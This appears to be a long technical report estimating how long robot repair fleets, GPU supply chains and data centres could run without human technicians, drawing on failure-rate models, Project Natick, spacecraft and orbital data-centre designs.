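Robots that the fleet can't fix are lost at a rate of λ(1 − f) per robot per hour. If the fleet starts with N₀ robots, the number left after t hours, and the time until half of them are gone, are:

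N(t) = N₀ × exp(−λ(1 − f)t)

half-life = ln 2 / (λ(1 − f))

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each fail once every 500 hours has two failures an hour. The 500-hour figure is an assumption, between the record of the old field robots and that of factory arms. If each repair takes five robot-hours, ten robots, or 1% of the fleet, are always busy with repairs. If robots can fix 95% of failures, the fleet permanently loses one robot every ten hours at first. Half the fleet is lost after 0.693 / (0.002 × 0.05), or about 6,930 hours, which is 9.5 months of continuous running.

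| Share of failures that robots can fix | Half-life, one failure per 500 hours | Half-life, one failure per 10 hours | Successful repairs per robot lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 days | 7 hours | 0 |
| 50% | 29 days | 14 hours | 1 |
| 90% | 4.7 months | 2.9 days | 9 |
| 95% | 9.5 months | 5.8 days | 19 |
| 99% | 4 years | 29 days | 99 |
| 99.9% | 40 years | 9.5 months | 999 |

The last few percentage points matter most. Raising the share of failures that other robots can fix from 90% to 95% doubles the half-life, and raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. More reliable hardware also extends the half-life. A robot that fails once every 50,000 hours and can't be repaired has the same half-life, four years, as one that fails every 500 hours but that other robots can fix 99% of the time. Manufacturers already claim that sort of reliability for factory arms, so making robots tougher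 may be the easier route.

At one failure per 10 hours, repair time also becomes a problem. Five-hour repairs would take half of the fleet's time, and ten-hour repairs would take all of it.

The model is optimistic. It assumes a constant failure rate, but gears wear out, and replacing one joint leaves the robot's other joints just as worn. After four years of continuous running, many joints would be near the end of their design life, so the 40-year figure is of little use. The model also leaves out the damage that repairs can cause. If 1% of successful repairs damage a second robot beyond help, a fleet that can fix 99% of failures loses robots twice as fast, which cuts its half-life from four years to two.

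Failures also have to be independent. A faulty software update could stop every robot on the same day, leaving none to make repairs, much as a single bug locked many of the drives in Meta's cluster. In a very small fleet, every robot could also be out of action at once by chance. With two robots, the one doing a five-hour repair has a 1% chance of failing before it finishes. At two failures every 500 hours, both would be out of action about once every 25,000 hours, or a little under three years. Keeping a few more robots makes this unlikely.

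Nobody appears to have measured f for a working robot. Judging by the experiments, it is close to zero for a robot designed for human technicians to service, covering perhaps a loose screw or a drained battery. It might be much higher for a robot with detachable hands, arms and computers, provided that the couplings survive and another robot can identify the failed module.

The largest assumption is that spare parts are unlimited. At one part per repair, a fleet of 1,000 robots that can fix 95% of failures would use 9,500 parts during its first half-life. At 99% it would use 49,500, because each robot would break more times before it was lost. Lost robots could be stripped for some of these parts, but at 95% each would have to supply 19 working parts of the types needed for other repairs. If forearms fail most often, the fleet would run out of forearms while it still had many working knees.

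## Replacement parts and the factories that make them

Even a repair fleet that never lost a robot would run out of parts, because every broken GPU that a robot or technician replaces uses up a spare. If between 1% and 9% of GPUs need replacing each year, a site with 100,000 of them uses up 1,000 to 9,000, as well as drives, transceivers, pumps and power supplies. Nobody can economically mend a broken wire inside a GPU chip, so factories have to keep making new ones.

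Even 9,000 GPUs would take up very little of a chip plant's time. NVIDIA's current design uses two large processor chips per GPU, and a 300 mm silicon wafer yields perhaps 50 good chips, so 9,000 GPUs need about 360 wafers. A large plant can process 1,000 wafers a day. But nobody knows how to build a plant a thousandth of the size. A modern plant costs US$20 billion or more, and it needs nearly all the same machines and suppliers whether it makes one wafer or a million.

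### One GPU, traced back to the mine

If the failed GPU belongs to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest platform, it contains 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and two dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

The last factory in the chain mounts finished GPUs on a circuit board with voltage regulators and connectors. *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Fort Worth plant that assembles such boards for the previous generation of GPUs. Before board assembly, a packaging plant joins the dies and memory through a layer of very fine wiring and fixes them to a substrate, a small board of copper and insulating film. NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future*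 (2026) names some of the companies that specialize in these steps, including SPIL and King Yuan Electronics, which were assembling and testing NVIDIA's chips more than two decades ago.

The memory comes from other plants. Each HBM stack is a pile of thinned memory dies with copper connections running vertically through it. A GPU with eight stacks of 12 dies contains about 100 memory dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM.

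The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor dies. A wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps over several months. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the surface, add metal or insulator, polish the result and repeat the process for the next layer. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine has over 100,000 parts and produces its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The machines also contain computers, so a factory needs existing chips to make new ones.

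Chipmaking also depends on raw materials, and Japanese companies supply most of the photoresist. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, much of it from mines around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024. They reopened within weeks, and stocks further down the supply chain covered the gap.

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 of these GPUs. Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems* reports a million components in the system. Particle News' *nvidia details vera rubin ai rack with 10x performance per watt*, a news aggregator's summary, reports 1.3 million, including about 1,300 microchips, from more than 80 suppliers in at least 20 countries. The 1,300 must be packaged chips, because the GPUs and their memory alone contain over 7,000 dies. NVIDIA (2026) reports hundreds of partners and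 more than 350 factories in 30 countries for the whole platform. That count probably leaves out most of the suppliers' own suppliers, such as the quartz mines.

### Machines that make themselves

Closure is the share of a production system's parts, materials and energy that the system can make for itself. A system with 100% closure could replace anything that broke and build copies of itself. Today's AI industry has high closure only if it is defined to include the world's mines, chemical plants and machine makers, and the people who work in them.

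The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproduction in the late 1940s. His machine had a constructor that could build anything from a written description, a copier that duplicated descriptions, and a controller. Given a description of itself, the machine would build a second machine, then copy the description and give the copy to the new machine. Because the machine copies the description as well as following it, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. In one version, the machine floated among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts of about eight kinds, such as girders, cutters and artificial muscles, so it only had to assemble them.

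NASA's 1980 summer study at the University of Santa Clara also tried to account for the parts. The team sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory that rockets would land on the Moon. Robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts, all on solar power. The seed would build a copy of itself in about a year. The team thought 90 to 96% closure was achievable and expected to import the rest from Earth, including electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Such imports became known as "vitamins" because the factory needs little of them by weight but can't work without them.

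The study also covered three questions about closure: whether the factory can make every kind of part it needs, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. A workshop that can machine any gear but needs a week for each may still wear out gears faster than it can replace them.

Robert Freitas, who helped edit the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the field in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) and listed 137 properties in which such designs can differ. The physical machines that had copied themselves did so by joining ready-made parts. Lionel Penrose's wooden blocks of the 1950s hooked together in the same pattern as a starting pair when he shook them. A robot at Johns Hopkins University assembled a copy of itself from a few Lego modules that already contained the motors and electronics.

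### Why 95% can mean total dependence

Engineers often measure closure by mass, which is a poor guide to what happens if imports stop. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure imports five tonnes for each copy of itself. If the dies in a Vera Rubin GPU are near the largest size that chip-making machines can print, the GPU and its memory contain roughly 5 grams of silicon. Five tonnes of silicon would be enough for a million GPUs and their memory.

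The rack gives the same result. Its 72 GPUs contain about 0.36 kg of silicon, and Particle News puts the rack's weight at nearly two tons. A factory that made everything except that silicon would have a closure of 99.98% by mass, or 99.9% by number of parts if it imported all 1,300 microchips, but it couldn't build a working rack without the imports.

The number of copies a factory can make depends on whichever imported part runs out first:

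copies = the smallest value of (stock of a part / number needed per copy)

Suppose each copy needs 50 imported motors and six imported controllers, and the factory has 10,000 motors and 600 controllers. The motors are enough for 200 copies, but the controllers run out after 100. If the factory made its own motors, its closure would rise considerably, but it could still make only 100 copies.

Making an imported part in-house can also lengthen the list of imports. A factory that makes its own ball bearings needs a grinding machine, which in turn needs abrasive wheels, a precise spindle and sensors. This is worthwhile if the factory can make most of those too. Chips are about the worst case, because one of ASML's machines would add over 100,000 parts to the list.

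3D printers can make only some of their own parts. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a printer that could print its own parts. In 2008 one of the printers made the plastic parts for a working copy, which were about half of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. A later design called Snappy reached 73% by its designer's count, mainly by replacing metal rods and screws with printed plastic. In both cases people bought the motors, heater and control electronics and put the printer together by hand.

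The electronics can be printed only in a very crude form. In 2024 Jorge Cañada and Luis Fernando Velásquez-García at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed simple logic circuits from plastic containing copper particles, without any semiconductor. Circuits like these might switch a motor on and off. If each printed switch took up one square millimetre, as many switches as a Vera Rubin GPU has transistors would cover a third of a square kilometre.

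### How far chip plants run themselves

New chip plants already move and process wafers with very little human labour. Hoists on ceiling rails carry wafers in sealed pods from machine to machine. Software chooses where each pod goes next and adjusts each machine's settings using measurements of earlier wafers. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* says people are "barely present at all" in the cleanrooms of the newest plants.

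Older plants rely on people much more. The Tom's Hardware article *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that workers there still push wafers around on carts, and that even modern plants need people to unpack deliveries and move materials between floors. STMicroelectronics, a European chip maker, expects to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its plants over the next few years. Its demonstration video showed one loading a wafer carrier into a machine, a job that newer plants automated long ago with simpler equipment.

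Maintenance is harder to automate than transport. The chamber of an etching machine, for example, collects residue that can flake off and ruin wafers. A technician has to open the chamber, take out worn rings and plates, clean the walls, fit new parts and tighten the bolts evenly. The machine then pumps the air out and processes test wafers until its results are back to normal. If a seal leaks or a bolt is too tight, the technician may have to start again.

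아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"* ("Automation will take eight years") summarises a white paper on automating maintenance of chip-making machines, published by industry bodies including SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers. According to the white paper, preventive maintenance still depends heavily on manual work and experience, and technicians often keep the records by hand. In a survey, 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix estimated that automating it would take 8.23 years on average, and about half expected ten. The main obstacle is a lack of standards. Machines differ in where a robot could reach in, how much it would have to lift and how they record data, and spare parts are packaged in different ways. The survey was small, and the organisations behind it want common standards, but the respondents include people from the companies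 that would use the robots.

Robots have started to do parts of the job. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* describes Dextro, which the American equipment maker Lam Research launched in 2024 to install, secure and clean consumable parts. Dextro is an arm on a cart that a technician brings to the machine and operates. Lam claims that it fits some parts more than twice as accurately as a person and avoids the 5% error rate common when people tighten bolts by hand. On the scale that Microsoft's engineers use for data centres, Dextro is partial automation at most.

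Samsung set up a permanent team for plant robots in September 2026 and will probably start with maintenance. It is still mapping robot routes, work areas and parts storage. Someone in the industry told the newspaper that chip plants should be quicker to automate than most workplaces because the routes and equipment are fixed. That is true of the factory floor, but the problem described in the white paper is inside the machines. Herald Business' *Tokyo Electron teams up with Nvidia to accelerate agentic AI, robotics solutions* reports a similar effort by the Japanese equipment maker, which plans to train maintenance robots in simulation and lengthen the time between cleanings, but the article gives no results yet. Longer intervals may help sooner than robots, because halving the number of cleanings halves the work, whether people or robots do it.

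Robots in chip factories have the best record at inspection, as they do in jet engines. Two of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots have made more than 90,000 inspections at GlobalFoundries' chip plants in Singapore since April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). That is around 200 a day for each robot, and 99% of missions have succeeded. The robots patrol the level below the cleanroom, which houses pumps and other support equipment, and look for problems but do not fix them. GlobalFoundries will start testing Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027, but the companies have not chosen its tasks yet.

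A chip plant also depends on knowledge that nobody has fully written down. Intel's "Copy Exactly" policy required new plants to match an existing one down to small details, because engineers couldn't be sure which details affected the chips. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. NVIDIA's operations chief, Deb Shoquist, describes a supplier in Taiwan who phones her at 3 a.m. with a fix for the latest problem. AI systems could learn some of this knowledge from maintenance records, though handwritten and inconsistent records would slow this down.

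Consumables are a more immediate limit. Etching chambers need new rings, polishing machines need pads and abrasive liquid, and nearly every step uses purified gas, water or chemicals. If deliveries stopped, even a plant with perfect maintenance robots would have to shut down once its supplies ran out.

### The "100% automated" line for Vera Rubin

聯合新聞網 (UDN)'s *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產* says that robot arms do all the assembly of each compute tray, the drawer that holds the GPUs and processors, and complete one tray a minute. Later reports by UDN and World Journal, in October 2026, described Foxconn's line as "100% automated", which taken literally would mean that robots could already build complete AI computers. NVIDIA's Dion Harris, however, also limited the claim to compute trays when he spoke at Foxconn's technology day on 30 October, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作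 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026).

The tray claim is believable because the new tray has no cables, hoses or fans for the robots to install. NVIDIA says this design cut assembly time from hours to one minute. The minute may be the interval between finished trays rather than the time taken to build one, with several robots working on different trays at once. Either way, the robots are assembling modules that other factories have already made and tested.

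A rack contains 18 compute trays, so the line could produce enough trays for one rack in 18 minutes. The rack also needs nine switch trays, a frame, power supplies and coolant pipes. People or robots then have to assemble the rack, check it for leaks, test it and load nearly two tons of equipment onto a lorry. NVIDIA and Foxconn don't appear to have said how much of that work robots do. Instrumental, which sells inspection software to electronics factories, describes the assembly of AI servers and racks as "largely manual". However, its example is the GB300, and the company benefits from making the work sound difficult.

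Neither company seems to have said who maintains the line either. People almost certainly do, as in other robotic factories. At one tray a minute, an hour's stoppage means 60 fewer trays, enough for three racks, so Foxconn has good reason to keep technicians and spare grippers close by. Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn are also building automated lines, according to World Journal. These lines will reduce the labour needed to build each server but barely change closure, because, like von Neumann's machine, they assemble parts that come from elsewhere.

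### Salvage and stockpiles

Without a chip plant, an operator could still take parts from retired machines. Suppose 100 servers have eight GPUs each, and one GPU has failed in every server. If the operator treats each server as a single unit, all 100 are out of use. A technician or robot could instead move the 700 working GPUs to fill 87 servers, with four left over. The 13 empty servers would provide spare fans, drives, memory and power supplies.

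Salvage works best for the parts that fail least. If GPUs break most often, retired servers will supply plenty of power supplies but few good GPUs. Salvaged parts are also worn, so a pump may have only a year or two left. Removing a module can damage it, which matters more when nobody can order another.

Many parts fit only one generation of machine. An H100 module won't work in a server built for the newer B200. Some server makers lock AMD processors to their own firmware, so a processor taken from one brand's server may not start in another's. In 2025, NVIDIA also dropped the V100, the GPU model in *DumpsterCluster*, from its main programming tools. This matters only to operators who need newer programs, because old software still runs on old GPUs. Whole racks are becoming somewhat more standardised. NVIDIA says its current racks share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits, which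 should make it easier to replace one rack with a different one.

New spares have no wear, but some deteriorate on the shelf. The table gives typical storage lives, which vary with the product and how carefully the operator stores it.

| Item | Typical storage life | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chips, sealed and dry | Well over 10 years | Moisture gets in or the contacts corrode |
| Nitrile rubber seals | About 15 years | The rubber hardens and cracks |
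| Lithium-ion batteries | 5 to 10 years | Capacity falls even without use |
| Aluminium electrolytic capacitors | 2 to 3 years before they need treatment | The insulating layer breaks down |
| Solder paste, refrigerated | 6 to 12 months | The flux reacts with the metal |
| Photoresist, refrigerated | 6 to 12 months | Its response to light changes |

Some of this ageing is reversible. Slowly raising the voltage across an old capacitor rebuilds its insulating layer, and baking a damp chip before soldering dries it out. A robot could do both jobs. Finished power supplies also contain capacitors, so spares kept in a warehouse need some upkeep too.

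Companies rarely keep large stocks of GPUs because newer models quickly make them poor value. NVIDIA claims, for example, that Vera Rubin handles ten times as much work from AI agents as the platform before it. An operator preparing for years without factories would still have reason to stockpile GPUs, because nobody could make newer ones. It should store finished GPUs rather than the materials for making them, since the GPUs could be kept in dry storage for a decade, while a chip plant relying on stored materials would have no usable photoresist after about a year.

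## How long a data centre could run without technicians

A spare GPU in dry storage is useful only if a person or robot can install it. Some computers have to run for years where neither can reach them. Those on spacecraft have run the longest, but the closest match to a data centre is a steel cylinder of servers that Microsoft left on the seabed for two years.

### A sealed data centre under the sea

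In June 2018, in an experiment called Project Natick, Microsoft lowered a 12.2-metre-long cylinder to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, 36 metres down. According to Microsoft, it held 864 standard servers in 12 racks, drew 240 kilowatts and was meant to run for up to five years without maintenance. Dry nitrogen filled the cylinder instead of air, and seawater carried away the heat. The operators took failed servers offline instead of repairing them, and expected to replace all the servers at once about every five years.

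Microsoft raised the cylinder in July 2020. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers had failed in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 that Microsoft ran in an ordinary data centre on land. The annual failure rates were therefore 0.3% under water and 2.8% on land, which fits Microsoft's claim that the underwater rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. Other published counts differ slightly. Microsoft puts the number of underwater servers at 864, and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* gives eight failures. Even with eight failures, the underwater servers failed at less than one-sixth the rate of those on land.

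A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to luck. But DCD's figures include only 14 failures, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 24.

Microsoft's team thinks fewer servers failed mainly because nitrogen corrodes metal less than oxygen does and because nobody was there to bump into things. DCD also credits the steady temperature. The experiment changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from the failure counts how much each one helped. The team sent failed servers and gas samples for analysis, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the results. It is at least plausible that keeping people out helped, since Microsoft's network engineers found that technicians often disturb healthy cables while fixing a faulty one.

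An AI data centre probably wouldn't gain as much. The Natick servers drew less than 300 watts each, while a server with eight H100 GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts. Nitrogen and an empty room would protect an AI data centre's connectors, but they wouldn't prevent memory errors or electromigration, which happen inside sealed chips. Natick also relied on workers on land to maintain the Orkney grid, which supplied its electricity by cable, though Spencer Fowers of the Natick team said in Microsoft's account of the retrieval that the servers ran well on a grid most data centres would consider unreliable.

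Microsoft has since stopped the project. "My team worked on it, and it worked," Noelle Walsh, who runs the company's cloud operations, told DCD, but she gave no explicit reason for ending it. Outside experts argue in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that the idea never made practical sense for businesses. Access was awkward because lowering and raising the cylinder each took a full day and needed unusually calm seas. When DCD asked Walsh whether the lesson was to build data centres with robots and no people, she said Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because new servers are so heavy, and that it still needed people.

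### Spacecraft that nobody can reach

NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977, and both were still sending data in 2025. They carry duplicates of their main computers and thrusters. In late 2023 Voyager 1 started sending unreadable data because a memory chip had failed. Engineers cut the affected program into pieces and moved them to other parts of the memory, using radio commands that took more than 22 hours to arrive. The chip is still broken, so this was fault tolerance rather than repair, and it depended on expert help from Earth. The probes' plutonium generators lose about 4 watts a year, so NASA has had to keep switching off instruments.

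A loss of power also ended the mission of Opportunity, a solar-powered rover that NASA expected to work on Mars for 90 days. It lasted more than 14 years, until a dust storm in 2018 blocked the sunlight.

Long-lived spacecraft such as Voyager are exceptional, and many others fail much sooner. They also do very little computing. Voyager's computers have about 70 kilobytes of memory in total, and the wires in chips of that era were hundreds of times wider than the narrowest wires in an AI processor. These spacecraft show that simple, lightly loaded electronics can outlast their power supply, but GPUs are complex and heavily loaded.

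### Plans for data centres in orbit

Companies such as Starcloud are developing satellites with powerful GPUs, and engineers planning AI data centres in space have to decide what happens when a GPU fails. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that a satellite's usable computing capacity changes over time. To deal with this, it relies largely on software that tracks what still works and can recover from faults after launch. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) warns that AI is advancing faster than engineers can design satellites, so fixed hardware may be obsolete by the time it launches.

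*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) works out in much more detail how to repair an orbital data centre. The design, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, delivers one megawatt to its computers. It has ten 100-kilowatt satellites, plus one in reserve, and 200 computing cartridges that a machine can pull out and replace. All the failure rates are planning assumptions, since nobody has run anything like it.

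On those assumptions, the system needs about 70 unexpected replacements a year and 323 to 349 planned ones. Together they require 560 to 700 hours of robot work and around 6.6 tonnes of deliveries a year. Planned replacements outnumber unexpected ones partly because Turyshev assumes that computing cartridges are replaced every four years, mostly to keep up with newer technology. An owner content to keep the old hardware running could skip these 50 replacements a year, but would still have to replace batteries and pumps as they wore out.

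Turyshev also considers leaving the satellites unserviced. Software would move work away from failed parts, and the owner would eventually replace the whole satellite. Turyshev thinks this is acceptable only while hidden failures and the need for upgrades stay small. Replacing five-tonne satellites every four years would also mean launching 12.5 tonnes a year per megawatt, ten times the mass needed to replace only their computing cartridges.

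The recommended design therefore uses robots and keeps enough spares for six months. Servicing one megawatt of hardware would take less than a fifth of one robot's available time, but Turyshev wants three or four robots so that one breakdown doesn't stop all repairs. Most would be specialised, and the one that changes cartridges would work much like the gripper in a tape library. If a robot broke, another robot, a spare or a visiting servicing craft would deal with it, and people would come only if all of those failed. Turyshev acknowledges that no mission has yet demonstrated repairing a disabled maintenance robot in orbit.

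A working reserve matters more than quick repair. In one of Turyshev's examples, the system loses a satellite every five years. If a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, average capacity falls by about 1%. If a reserve satellite takes over within a day, it falls by less than 0.01%, and the repair is not urgent.

### How quickly 100,000 GPUs would fail

The simplest estimate for a data centre on Earth assumes that power and cooling never stop, and that every GPU has the same chance of failing permanently in any year, regardless of its age or whether others fail. If nobody replaces the failed GPUs, the number still working declines exponentially. At 9% a year, the rate from Meta's Llama 3 training run, half would have failed after about 7.7 years (0.693 / 0.09). Of 100,000 GPUs, about 91,000 would still work after one year and 64,000 after five.

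The result is much worse if one failed GPU puts a whole server out of use. A server with eight GPUs then fails at eight times the rate of a single GPU, or 72% a year, and half of the 12,500 servers have failed after 11.6 months. After five years only about 340 servers, with 2,700 GPUs, would still be running. Another 61,000 working GPUs would sit unused in servers with at least one failed GPU.

Larger groups of GPUs are even more fragile. Some training methods split each calculation across dozens of closely linked GPUs, so one failure reduces what the whole group can do. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that when 0.1% of GPUs have failed, only 94% of groups of 64 are fully available (0.999⁶⁴). In its simulated cluster, more than 0.1% of GPUs were out of service for 81% of a 15-day period, even though each broken GPU returned after three to five days. Without repairs, and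 at an annual GPU failure rate of 9%, only 62% of groups of 64 would be intact after a month.

A stock of spares delays the decline. If the site has 10,000 spare GPUs, equal to 10% of those installed, and loses 9,000 a year, the stock lasts about 13 months, but a technician or robot has to fit each one. If the operator instead keeps those spares in 1,250 complete standby servers, software can bring them into service without anyone touching them. However, each failed GPU then takes a whole server out of service, so the site loses 9,000 servers a year and uses up the standbys in seven weeks.

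*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems came up almost every week, which is about as often as a 9% annual failure rate would predict for that many GPUs (43 faults a year). If every fault had been permanent, the fifth would have left the job one server short after about six weeks.

The table shows how the results change with the loss rate.

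| GPUs lost each year | Half of GPUs gone | Half of eight-GPU servers gone | 10% spare GPUs used up | 10% standby servers used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 8.7 years | 10 years | 15 months |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 5 months |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 11.6 months | 13 months | 7 weeks |
| 13% | 5.3 years | 8 months | 9 months | 5 weeks |

The longest times in the table are unrealistic because chips wear out. If the annual loss rate stayed at 3% for five years and then rose by three percentage points a year, half of the GPUs would be gone after about 10 years, instead of 23 years at a constant 3%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the real ageing curve for modern AI chips. Extrapolating from the failure rate measured in Natick's servers gives a similarly unrealistic result, with half of them still working after about 200 years.

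### Why 9% may be too high

The 9% figure includes many faults that a reset fixed. Counting every fault as a dead GPU can be misleading, as other interruption records show. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. If each failure had destroyed a GPU, the job would have lost about 1,100 GPUs a year, more than it was running on.

The failure rate also varies widely over time. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that one cluster had about 2.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in some periods and 17.5 in others. If each server had eight GPUs and each failure meant losing one, the cluster would lose 11% of its GPUs a year at the lower rate and 80% at the higher rate. Faulty network links on a few servers caused a spike in failures in early summer 2024, which replacing GPUs wouldn't have fixed.

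The true loss rate for GPUs could therefore be close to 1%. But other parts can also disable a server, and they made up seven of the eight replacements in the cluster of second-hand V100s. So 9% per GPU may be less pessimistic for whole servers than it seems.

### Power, cooling and supplies from outside

At a site with 100,000 GPUs, one GPU failure barely reduces capacity, while a failed pump or transformer can shut down a whole row or hall. Data centres therefore install more pumps and transformers than they need, but the spares protect a site well only if someone repairs the first unit to fail.

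Turyshev assumes that 4% of pumps fail unexpectedly each year. If a cooling loop has two pumps and needs one, the chance that both have failed after five years without repairs is:

(1 − exp(−0.04 × 5))² = 3.3%

Without repairs, a cooling loop with two pumps has about a 3% chance of having both out at once at some point in five years. A site with 100 such loops would expect to lose about three of them in that time, along with the servers they cool. If someone replaces each failed pump within a week, the chance for each loop falls to about 0.03%.

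The table lists typical upkeep. Turyshev's intervals are for equipment in orbit, and the others reflect common practice on the ground.

| Equipment | What it needs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, valves and their controllers | Replacement | 10 years (Turyshev) |
| Power converters and distribution units | Replacement | 10 years (Turyshev) |
| Batteries | Replacement | 6 years (Turyshev); 3 to 5 years for sealed lead-acid, 10 or more for lithium-ion |
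| Coolant | Tests, topping up, clean filters | Several times a year |
| Large transformers | Oil tests; eventual replacement | Every year; 25 to 40 years |
| Backup generators | Inspection; a 30-minute run under load | Every week; every month (under NFPA 110, an American standard for emergency power) |
| Stored diesel | Treatment or replacement | About every year |

Transformers have few moving parts and should outlast several generations of GPUs. Cooling is a more immediate worry because a slow leak or a clogged filter can shut down a cooling loop within months. Pumps can run for years, but somebody has to clean the filters in front of them. Operators could install automatic valves, larger filters and tanks of spare coolant more easily than they could build a robot to do the same work.

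A data centre depends most on supplies from outside the site. At full load, 12,500 servers drawing 10 kilowatts each need 125 megawatts. If the grid fails, batteries usually carry the load for some minutes while the generators start. The generators then burn about 34,000 litres of diesel an hour, roughly one road tanker's worth. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep a day or two. Even with unlimited fuel, the generators could run for only about 10 to 21 days before someone had to service them, because diesel engines typically need new oil after 250 to 500 hours.

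Sites that cool by evaporation can run only as long as they have water. Evaporating a litre removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing 125 megawatts of heat takes at least 4.5 million litres a day. Microsoft says that data centres on land use up to 4.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would be 14 million litres a day. No practical tank would last long at that rate. Closed cooling systems that release heat through radiators avoid this problem, but they use more electricity in hot weather, and someone has to clean the radiators.

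### Four ways to run the site

How long the site lasts depends on what it has in place of technicians. The table uses the 9% loss rate and assumes the grid is working at the start. The times for power and cooling are rough judgements, because nobody has tested how long a large AI site can run unattended.

| Case | What happens to the computing | What probably stops the site first |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | A job using every GPU stops after about an hour; half of independent servers last about a year | For one big job, the first GPU fault |
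| Fault tolerance only | Half of the GPUs last up to 7.7 years | A cooling fault or long power cut, within months to a few years |
| Robots with a fixed stock | Full size for about 13 months, then a slow decline | Lack of spare GPUs at full size; later, lack of pump, battery or robot parts |
| Robots with continuing supply | Full size for as long as deliveries continue | A repair the robots can't do, or a long break in deliveries |

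In the *no repair* case, neither machines nor software work around a fault. Nine thousand GPU faults a year is about one an hour, and a job that needs every GPU stops at the first fault. A data centre whose servers work independently would run much longer, because each fault stops only one server.

*Fault tolerance* lets the site keep using the hardware that still works. To come close to the 7.7-year half-life, the software has to use servers with seven, six or even one working GPU, which is easier for small jobs than for large training runs. GPUs then fail slowly enough that shared equipment probably fails first. That could happen one hall at a time as pumps break and filters clog, or all at once if a power cut outlasts the fuel. If grid power returns, software can restart the servers unless a circuit breaker has to be reset by hand.

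*Robots with a fixed stock* can swap individual GPUs, so a 10% stock of spares lasts 13 months instead of seven weeks. When the spares run out, the robots can combine parts from broken servers and keep most of the surviving GPUs in use. The limit is then whichever part the operator bought too few of. The robots also use up parts, and the fleet shrinks if it can't fix all its own breakdowns. A careful operator might plan for five or ten years of reduced service by buying more pumps, batteries and robot joints than seem necessary, since these cost much less than GPUs.

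Such a plan could fail if many identical parts broke at once, which Turyshev warns can happen because of a manufacturing defect or contaminated coolant. The spares may have the same defect, so the stock should include parts from different batches.

With *continuing supply*, the stock only has to cover delays. Turyshev's rule is to hold the number of parts the site expects to use before the next delivery, plus a margin for bad luck:

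stock = D + 2.33 × √D

The stock of spare GPUs should cover the number expected to fail while the site waits for a delivery, plus a margin that should be enough about 99% of the time. If deliveries take six months and the site loses 9,000 GPUs a year, it would expect to use 4,500 spares and should stock about 4,660. Spares equal to less than 5% of the site's GPUs would therefore be enough, as long as factories elsewhere kept making GPUs and failures stayed independent.

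The remaining limit is the jobs that robots can't finish. Turyshev's design needs about 400 jobs per megawatt each year, or 50,000 for a 125-megawatt site. Robots that complete 99% of them would leave 500 unfinished every year, and robots that complete 99.9% would leave 50. Turyshev sets 99.9% as the minimum for the first megawatt and 99.99% as the goal. If each unfinished job takes a person 12 hours, Turyshev's middle estimate, four people could clear 50 of them in about a month. A site without resident technicians may therefore still need a visiting crew once a year.

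Some repairs would be hard to postpone. Replacing a large transformer means disconnecting high-voltage cables and lifting a machine that can weigh over 100 tonnes. Operators could install a spare in advance and have the site switch to it automatically, but after a second failure the site would need a crane, a lorry and people who can operate them.

### One model or a whole cluster

An AI model needs far less hardware to run than to train. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H100s. Larger models may need several servers or a rack, but that is still a tiny part of the data centre.

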